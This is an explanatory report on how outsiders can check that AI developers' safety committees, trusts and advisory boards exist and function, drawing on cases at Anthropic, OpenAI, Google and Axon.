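# How outsiders can verify that an AI developer's safety governance bodies exist and function

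## What safety governance bodies are, and what it means for one to function

A safety governance body is any standing group, such as a committee, trust, council or advisory group, that an AI developer says oversees, reviews or advises on the safety of its AI. Companies that build the most capable AI systems set up such bodies, most of which work alongside a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which risks it tests for, what it does when they appear, and who decides. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a framework in May 2025.

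Outsiders have trouble telling whether any of this works. The company knows if its committee meets, what the members read and whether anyone listens to them, while the public mostly sees the announcement. Homewood and colleagues describe an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, boards of directors and senior managers. Some of the overseers therefore share the outsiders' problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's main safety committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results."

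### Kinds of body

What outsiders need to verify depends first on the kind of body. The most familiar kind is a committee of the board of directors, which has the advantage that directors can replace senior executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, places the committee within its own board.

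A trust outside the company can choose its directors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members hold no financial stake in the company and have the power to select a majority of its board. Such a trust influences any given model largely through the directors it picks, which makes its influence hard to trace.

Internal advisory groups consist of the company's own staff. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that, as a last step, the group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and tells leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

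External advisory councils bring in people from outside the company, usually to advise on one subject. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* advises the company on its approach to users' well-being. In a short Bloomberg item, Coulton (2025) reported that OpenAI also planned a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders.

Two companies could also share a review board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board with its own legal identity could contract with more than one company, gaining expertise and spreading its costs. For outsiders, the advantage would be that they could compare the two companies' accounts of the same board.

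Outsiders can find it hard to tell even which safety governance bodies a single developer has. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the bodies that they said "hold oversight responsibility for safety" there. These were the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They did not explain what the council does or who sits on it.

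These bodies judge whether the work of a developer's safety teams is good enough for the decision at hand. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, study how models reason and build the filters that block misuse. Anthropic, for instance, has teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and safeguards. A developer could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have nobody with the authority to stop a launch. The two roles can overlap. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are company leaders, so some of them may review work from their own departments.

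### What six developers claim

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the stated arrangements of nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, stopped collecting evidence for this edition on 3 June 2026. The index does not cover Microsoft, so Microsoft's row uses the older account by Schuett and colleagues and may be out of date.

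| Developer | Bodies it claims | Power it claims for them | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee; Safety Advisory Group | The committee can delay a release or reverse a decision; the group recommends | Company leadership |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust; board of directors | Both receive risk reports; both must approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risk that rivals already pose | Chief executive, with a Responsible Scaling Officer |
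| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council and two other councils, under version 2.0 of its framework | Review and approval of response plans | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Microsoft | AETHER Committee (as of 2023) | Advice to leadership | No information |
| Meta | Board of directors; an internal governance function | General oversight of compliance; periodic review of risk management | Chief AI Officer |
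| xAI | None | None | Not stated |

The Future of Life Institute took these claims largely from the companies' own frameworks and survey answers. Some of the claims give outsiders more to check than others. Google DeepMind's current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, leaves the release decision to an unnamed "function", so outsiders cannot ask who its members are. The institute concluded that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It also could not tell whether Anthropic's board and trust can veto an ordinary release decision or are only told about it promptly.

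Meta's well-known Oversight Board has binding powers over content on Facebook and Instagram, not over AI models. Under Meta's AI framework, the company's directors oversee compliance in general but have no explicit power over the release of a model.

### Six questions

Saying that a body "functions" makes several claims at once. It helps to consider them separately because the evidence for each is different.

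1. Does the body exist? There should be more to it than a name in a blog post, such as a charter or a legal registration.
2. Who sits on it? This includes who appointed the members and who can remove them.
3. Does it meet? A body that exists on paper may never have convened.
4. Is it informed? The members need the test results and the bad news, early enough to use them.
5. Does it decide? Some bodies settle a matter, and others hear about it after someone else has settled it.
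6. Does the company follow its decisions? For a body that only advises, the test is whether leadership considered the advice before acting and gave reasons for departing from it.

These questions go roughly from easiest to hardest to answer. A web page may be enough to show who the members are, but finding out what they knew on a given day usually takes internal documents or a witness.

Suppose a developer announces a Model Safety Board of five people. The company posts a charter, the members list the role on their own websites, and the board meets every quarter while a secretary takes minutes. In March the board receives a twelve-page summary of the tests on a new model. The product team wrote the summary and left out the one test in which the model gave working help with a cyberattack. The agenda lists the launch "for noting" because the chief executive has already promised customers a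 date in April. The board makes only one decision at that meeting, that the company must switch on a misuse monitor before launch. Engineers don't switch it on until August, months after the promised launch date.

The members of this board did not know the most important fact about the model, had no authority to decide on the launch, and gave one instruction, which the company disregarded. An outsider who confirmed only that the board exists, that its members are real and that it meets would find no problem, and even the minutes may be accurate. To discover these failures, someone would have to compare the test file, the agenda and the engineering log.

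Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, argue for changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A duty only to have a committee would ensure that the body exists, but not that it functions. The invented company could comply by making the body's five members directors, and the March meeting could go exactly as before.

### How the design decides what there is to verify

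Schuett and colleagues give the most systematic account of the choices involved in designing such a body. They define an ethics board as a collective body that promotes an organisation's ethical behaviour, and ask which choices would help it reduce risks from AI. They were writing for companies, but outsiders can use the same options to work out what evidence each type of body should leave behind.

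The first distinction between safety governance bodies is their legal form. An external board is a separate legal entity, and a contract sets out its relationship with the company. For example, Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a limited liability company, and that company contracts with the members of Meta's Oversight Board. Each of these steps produces a document. An internal board is part of the company, which controls its structure, activities and membership. Management or the directors can disband it at any time, and it may leave no record outside the company.

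An outsider can learn more from the rules for appointing and removing board members than from the members' names. If the company appoints every new member, it can steer the board over time, so Schuett and colleagues favour boards that choose their own successors. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for a decision a member made. How often a board meets also matters. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an eleven-member ethics board with two official meetings a year, and two meetings leave little time to examine individual products in depth. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 for someone who attended both.

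Internal and external bodies differ most in their access to information. Insiders see some material by default and know whom to ask. External members depend on public sources and on what the company decides to share, and the company may withhold a result, deliver it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources, and expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective. A sceptical outsider should therefore check whether the charter lets the body demand documents, speak to staff without a manager present, and hire experts, because a body with none of these rights has to rely on what management tells it.

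Governance bodies also differ in whether their decisions bind the company. A contract can make an external board's decisions legally binding, although the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores them is liability for breach. For an internal board, binding force is "very difficult, if not impossible" to secure. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory. The company's framework allows leadership to reject the group's recommendations, so an outsider who learned of a launch against the group's advice would have found a disagreement but no rule violation. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group.

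Smaller procedural rules can matter as much. If the quorum (the number of members who must be present for a valid vote) is too high, the board will tend not to act. A board that can meet only when the company asks will miss emergencies that the company would rather handle alone. Rules on minutes determine whether a record exists, but the record need not be public. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, circulates minutes to its members within a week but does not publish them.

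This reasoning rests on a handful of cases up to early 2023. The paper did not measure whether boards of one design prevented more harm than boards of another. Schuett and colleagues themselves hold that having a board is not enough. Most of its value, they say, depends on its members and their willingness to pursue its mission, and a charter cannot supply that willingness.

### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

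Auditors use two terms to distinguish a good charter from a working body. A control is any rule or step meant to prevent something going wrong, such as "the safety board must approve each model before release." It has design effectiveness if it would work if followed as written, and operating effectiveness if people actually followed it over some period.

Testing the design of the approval rule requires little more than the documents. The auditor checks whether approval must come before release, whether the members must receive the full test results, and whether they may refuse. Testing the rule's operation requires a list of what happened. If the company released eight models in a year, the auditor looks for eight approvals, each dated before the launch, and for signs that the members had the results when they voted. If the auditor finds only six, the control failed twice, even if the charter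 is well written. A single well-documented approval, which a company might choose to publicise, shows only that the control worked once.

Either can be present without the other. The invented Model Safety Board might have had an excellent charter that everyone ignored. An advisory group might meet before every launch, exactly as its rules require, under rules that let leadership overrule it each time. Outsiders can discover the advisory group's weakness by reading its charter, but they can't learn from a charter whether anyone ignored the Model Safety Board, because it was written before the board's meetings took place.

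The sorting of evidence by Homewood and colleagues runs close to this distinction. They separate structural information, which concerns how an organisation intends to govern itself, from procedural information on how it puts those intentions into practice and operational information on how staff carry out the procedures. Charters and organisation charts are structural. Internal reports are procedural, and staff interviews are operational. (Technical information, about the models and the infrastructure, makes a fourth type.)

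The distinction matters when a company announces that an outside firm has reviewed its governance. A compliance review is an outside check of whether a company follows its own safety framework. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues set out, the reviewer consults only structural sources. The company could then truthfully announce that an independent firm had carried out a compliance review, even if the firm had read only the charter and the organisation chart and had learned nothing about what happened in meetings.

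## Confirming that a body exists and who sits on it

Outsiders can usually find out whether a safety governance body exists, and who sits on it, without help from inside the company. There are five kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest: the company's web page, a published charter, a filing with a company registry, a filing with a securities regulator, and confirmation from the members. This ranking is approximate because members can best confirm their own appointments, but a legal document is better evidence of what the body is allowed to do.

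Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a useful example because outsiders have tried all five methods on it. The trust is meant to have five trustees. It holds a special class of Anthropic's stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that corporate law pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. It wanted most of its directors to also answer to a stockholder with no money at stake.

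### The company's web page

A web page proves that the company has publicly claimed the body exists, and it usually names the members. Those names are good evidence when they belong to well-known people, who could publicly deny a false claim. In mid-2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, had joined the trust. If that had been false, he could have denied it the same day. Names that outsiders can't trace are weaker evidence, because a company could list them for a body that doesn't exist.

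The main danger is that pages go out of date or leave things out. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Zach Robinson and Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in 2026. Of those five, only Shah was still a trustee in the announcement of Bernanke's appointment, which also listed Richard Fontaine, the head of a think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court.

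Departures tend to get less notice than arrivals. Anthropic (2026) reported that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms in the body of a post whose headline mentioned only Cuéllar's appointment. The blogger behind AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had complained some time earlier that Anthropic would not say who was then on the trust, or even on the board. An outsider should therefore save dated copies of such pages and compare them. Together with press reports, they give this history:

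| Date | Change | Seats filled, of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's board names the first trustees | 5 |
| 21 January 2026 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | Probably 3 |
| June or July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves for an executive post at Anthropic | 3 |
| 21 October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joins | 4 |

Press reports also contain errors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) gives July as the month Bernanke joined, but *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published five days later in the same magazine, gives June.

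### A published charter

A charter shows what the company has committed to on how many members the body has, who appoints them and what they may demand to see. Outsiders can download the charter if it is published, or ask for it and record any refusal if it isn't. Charters mislead when the company releases only a summary, or when another agreement removes powers the charter grants.

The trust's charter is its trust agreement, which was still not public on 7 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a user of the LessWrong forum called loops. Loops adds that nothing requires the trust to make public filings about the agreement. Outsiders therefore depend on descriptions from interested parties. Apart from Anthropic's own, the fullest is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were all outside lawyers to the company when it designed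 the trust.

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim mirrors the company's. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee with narrow powers, so at least one professional firm outside Anthropic should be able to confirm that the trust exists.

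The lawyers were vaguer about who can overrule the trustees. They wrote that a "supermajority" of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the company, or stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could enforce it. They didn't give the percentages or the holding period, so readers can't judge how secure the trustees are.

### A corporate filing

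A company registry holds the legally binding version of a company's rules, along with its dates. In mid-2024, the blogger at AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, with past versions, from the state of Delaware, where the company is incorporated. The blog's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* clarified much of what the company and its lawyers had left vague.

Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and Morley and colleagues had described the steps as one director out of five, then two, then three. The certificate gave dates for the later steps, allowing the trust to elect two directors starting in July 2024 and three starting in November 2024. Someone relying on the press might have missed this, since Kahn still wrote in October 2026 that the trust would "eventually" elect a majority.

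The certificate also contained the missing percentages, at least for changes to the certificate itself. Until November 2025, stockholders could change the trust's powers there with either 75% of all votes, excluding the trust's own, or separate majorities of the founders' voting stock, the stock from Anthropic's first big funding round (Series A) and the other voting preferred stock, the kind held by later investors. After that date, the overall threshold rose to 85%, and the separate votes required 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other preferred stock.

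Either way, at least 75% of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five, that meant four people, so once the trust had chosen three directors, at least two of them would have had to vote for the change. The blogger at AI Lab Watch thought this gave the trust a lot of protection against changes to the certificate, but was less sure about the trust agreement, which might contain an easier route.

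A registry stores what companies send it, so an entry is good evidence that somebody filed a document but much weaker evidence that the body it describes has ever met. Certificates can also depend on documents that outsiders have not seen. Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and loops noticed that the new version took its definition of "Founders" from a voting agreement that was not public. The trust seems to be a party to that agreement, and loops raised the possibility that the agreement obliges the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

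Nor does a certificate give the names of the people in the seats, so loops matched them up from other sources:

- Holders of common stock elect two directors. These are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Investors with voting preferred stock elect one, Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust elects four. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of these seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

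When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had chosen him, so loops worked it out by elimination. Anthropic did credit the trust with appointing Narasimhan.

On 7 October 2026 the trust had the right to fill a majority of the board's seats, but because one seat was empty, its directors were only three of the six people on the board. In a tie, the chief executive normally has the deciding vote. An outsider who read only the certificate would have wrongly concluded that the trust's directors could outvote everyone else.

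### A securities filing

Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone can read it on the SEC's website. The S-1 is stronger evidence than a web page because the company can face legal liability for false statements in it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, confirms the trust's main power, which is that its Class T stock generally lets it elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board's "authorized members". The stock has no economic rights. Lichtenberg adds that a 1-for-1,000 reverse split in September reduced the trust's holding to a single share, and that the holding has no expiry date. Lichtenberg also names the four trustees then serving, Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and notes that one seat was empty.

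The filing also shows limits on the trust's power. A company owned by the seven co-founders would receive one share of another special class, Class F, carrying 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not pick. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

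Outsiders also learned about other bodies from the filing. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, describes a safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell. According to loops, the trust fills both their seats. Knowing who the members are answers only the first two of the six questions.

The Reuters reporters also found that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board has made it easier for management to sit on the committee.

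A careless reader can still misread a securities filing. The SEC does not vouch for it, and the cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents. The number of "authorized members" includes empty seats, so it does not show that Kreps's seat was vacant. The October version was also preliminary. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the company as having gone public by 20 November, and a careful outsider would compare the final prospectus with the first one.

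Some of the most useful material is in the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 of them. Readers can check the exhibit list for the trust agreement and the voting agreement, which loops had thought Anthropic might publish as part of the share offering.

### The members themselves

The evidence described so far all comes from the company or its lawyers, even when a government office stores it. Members can independently confirm that they sit on a body, and sometimes do so without being asked. Christiano published a personal statement when he joined OpenAI's board, and Kreps announced his resignation from Anthropic's board on his LinkedIn page. A quotation in a company's press release is weaker evidence because the company controls the text, but a well-known person is unlikely to leave a false quotation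 uncorrected.

An outsider who writes to a named member could ask four things:

1. When did your appointment begin, and who chose you? The answer can expose a list that is out of date, and it would settle small conflicts like the one over Bernanke's starting month.
2. When did the body last meet, and were you there? This is the quickest way to discover a body that exists only on paper.
3. What does the role pay, and who pays it? Anthropic's position is that trustees receive pay only for their time and service. A trustee could confirm this without giving the amount.
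4. May you speak about the body in public without the company's permission? A member who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to report a problem.

None of these questions requires disclosing a test result or a trade secret, so a member with ordinary confidentiality duties could answer most of them.

Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported on 4 August that Cuéllar had become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee since January. The trust is supposed to be independent of management and chooses its own new members, and Bernanke joined it only weeks before Cuéllar's move. An outsider would want to know when Cuéllar and Anthropic began to discuss the job, and whether he then stepped back from the trust's decisions. He may well have done so, but membership lists would not show it.

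Members often do not answer questions. When student reporters asked Stubbs about his appointment, he declined to comment and directed all inquiries to Anthropic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He had only just joined, and his statement in the company's announcement had already confirmed his seat, so there is no reason to find his refusal suspicious. But it left the company answering questions for someone whose job is to oversee it.

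One member's silence is weak evidence, because a busy member of an active committee is about as likely to ignore a stranger's email as a forgotten member of an idle one. It is more informative if every member refers questions to the company's press office, which suggests that they cannot or will not speak for themselves. That bears on the body's independence but doesn't show whether it meets. A clear denial, such as "I left last year" or "I never agreed to join", is far stronger evidence than silence and is hard for a company to explain away.

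The reporters learned from other people that, before joining the trust, Stubbs had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped it secure access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. That work gave him no financial stake in the company, but a reader judging his independence would probably want to know about it. Employers, universities and local newspapers are good places to look for such connections.

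All of these checks presuppose a name, so an outsider cannot even begin them on a body like Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function.

### Whether stockholders could override the trust

The blogger at AI Lab Watch argued that the trust might be powerless even if an outsider has confirmed that it exists, that its trustees are real and that it can elect most of the board. If a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, the trustees keep their powers only as long as they do nothing that those stockholders strongly dislike. Trustees who know this may hold back even if the stockholders never use their power. The blogger also worried that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to change the trust easily.

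The blogger could also think of no serious downside for Anthropic in publishing the percentages, and concluded that the company was probably hiding weak terms. One reader went further, replying that few boards are very effective, so outsiders should expect little from such structures until they see good evidence, even if that evidence is hard to provide.

Anthropic describes the trust as an experiment. It wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes are high, but doubted that anyone could get such a design right at the first attempt. It therefore included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders act alone. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power, because the company expected there to be less need for changes by then. Anthropic also said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

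The later evidence only partly supports the critic. The inference from secrecy looks weaker now, because the blogger found no major problem in the certificate and counted this as a small point in Anthropic's favour. The worry about Amazon and Google is also weaker, since Lichtenberg reports that both hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

Overriding the trust may still be possible. The blogger loops found no provision in the September 2026 certificate that let other stockholders overrule the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A few weeks later, the S-1 set out the new share classes, including one that gives employees votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the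 people best placed to override the trust would be insiders, whereas loops had worried about outside investors. Whether that is better depends on whom one expects to abandon the mission first, but it is little reassurance if the trust exists to check management.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. The membership gives this view some support. The four trustees as of October 2026 come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation, is no longer a trustee.

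The trust could also fail by not using its powers, and outsiders can check some of the relevant dates. According to AI Lab Watch, the trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023. Anthropic announced the choice, Kreps, in May 2024, about eight months later, and the blogger could find no explanation for the delay. Narasimhan joined the board on 14 April 2026 and Kreps left in May, so the four directors the trust is known to have chosen served together for less than seven weeks.

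Kreps's seat was still vacant on 7 October. The delay may be justified, since suitable directors are scarce and many have conflicts of interest with a company as large as Anthropic. The trust also had only three trustees from August until Stubbs arrived. But the trustees appoint both directors and new trustees, and their directors lost the majority without any stockholder overriding the trustees.

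## Boards and teams that were dissolved, bypassed or left idle

Some other bodies have had more serious problems than an empty seat on a trust. Google cancelled an advisory council before it had met, and Axon announced a product weeks after its ethics board had voted against a much narrower version. OpenAI has ended or reorganised four safety teams since 2024. Participants in several of these cases later wrote about them, so outsiders can compare the companies' claims with their actions and see which signs of trouble appeared first.

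### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google introduced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on hard questions such as facial recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, named the members, promised four meetings that year starting in April, and said Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, all of which outsiders could check.

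Google ended its AI ethics council on 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing it, and none of the council's meetings took place. According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, one person declined the invitation within a week, and Google's staff petitioned against another. Google gave the news to Vox (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). It also added a note at the top of the original announcement, explaining that the council "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment".

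Outsiders know what the first meeting of Google's ATEAC would have covered only because a member wrote about it. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalled that the council was going to spend a whole day testing a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected council members to give. The eight outsiders, chosen partly for their bluntness, never got to question the policy.

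### Axon's ethics board

Before it collapsed, Axon's board had influenced the company. In 2019 the board published a 42-page report which concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use, and Axon pledged to keep the technology off its body cameras (Biometric Update, *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*). The board's operating principles also required Axon to consult it, according to its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman.

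Axon's board spent more than a year considering a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. The version it examined would have let police use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against even a pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they drew up the controls they would want and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with AI surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered that use. Friedman told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

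Nine members resigned. One of them, Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters about the resignations before the group published its letter, and Smith had paused the Taser drone project by Sunday 5 June, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). Smith said the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation", according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). The former members did not publish their full reasons for the 8–4 vote until their report of January 2023.

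Accounts differ on the size of the Axon AI Ethics Board. Schuett and colleagues say that nine of its eleven members resigned, and the board said in an earlier report that it had eleven members. But the members who resigned put the number at twelve in Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, and an 8–4 vote requires twelve people.

These resignations ended Axon's best source of independent advice, but they are also about as good as an outsider could hope for as evidence of how the board had worked until then. In their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), the nine members gave the vote count, described the plan they had examined, and named the commitment that Axon had broken. They also listed earlier occasions when the company had listened to them, such as when it withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. They could not have written this statement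 if the board had never met or had seen products only after launch.

The nine also made clear that they could accept being overruled. They had joined an advisory board, and Axon had rejected their advice before. They left when the company rushed ahead without consulting them.

Most resignations are weaker evidence than this. The person who turned down a seat on Google's council revealed nothing about the council's work, because it had not done any work yet. A resignation letter is stronger evidence when it contains details that only a working member would have. A lack of resignations shouldn't reassure outsiders either, because members of an idle board have little to resign over.

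Outsiders could check much less about Axon's next advisory body. In September 2022 the company set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon declined to make members available for interviews.

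In 2019, outsiders could read 42 pages of the old board's reasoning on facial recognition. When Axon returned to the technology in December 2025, with a pilot in the Canadian city of Edmonton, Axon (2025) wrote in a post that it was proceeding "with insights from" the new council and another team. That phrase would be true whether the council had backed or opposed the pilot. Friedman objected publicly in an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, but as a former chair he had no more access than anyone else.

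### OpenAI's safety teams

Safety committees depend on research teams for the test results they review, and a company can neglect or break up a team much as it can a board.

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike then wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

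For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that share. The company's quarterly budgets gave it much less, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Most of the six said the problem grew worse after Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. One disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

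Even so, an outsider would have had trouble proving that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI also pledged the 20% to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so compute used by other teams might count. An online summary called *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* puts the real share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. If that is right, the share would still fit the third reading, which gave OpenAI until July 2027 to make up the difference.

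OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike publicly, describing an approach with more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024), the team's work would move into the company's broader research.

The AGI Readiness team ended more quietly. It advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. Its leader, Miles Brundage, one of the nine who had resigned from Axon's board, left in October 2024. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* described the news of the team's end as "buried" in his announcement. The team's economics group moved under OpenAI's chief economist, Quartz reported, and the other members went to various teams. In a statement carried by NBC DFW,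 OpenAI's spokesperson praised Brundage's decision to do independent research.

Some of the AGI Readiness team's projects were to go to another team, Mission Alignment, according to *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. Altman had announced Mission Alignment only a month earlier. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in recent weeks and had made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling this a "routine reorganisation". By August Achiam had left as well. Anyone who accepted in 2024 that AGI Readiness's work had been reassigned would have needed to check again sixteen months later.

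It isn't clear how much oversight OpenAI lost when it disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission, which sounds more like communications than safety. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". An outsider would want to know what the team's seven members produced before counting the disbanding as the loss of a safety team.

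### The disputed end of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, as part of "streamlining" before a public share offering. Other outlets repeated the story. OpenAI denied it on 18 August, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company added that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

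Engadget and TNW then responded differently to OpenAI's denial. Engadget updated *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) to apologise for "inaccurate information", and the update lists only one change, that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. TNW apologised for not asking OpenAI before publishing *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but did not withdraw the article and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report either.

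Both sides agree that senior people are in charge of separate risk areas, and neither says the work is stopping. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle that, because several leaders can report to one executive without ever meeting to combine their findings.

TNW also makes a fair case for the new arrangement. Warnings sent to a central risk team can pile up unread, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical level. People at OpenAI were still running tests and acting on the results, though the company had not said who decided to slow the work.

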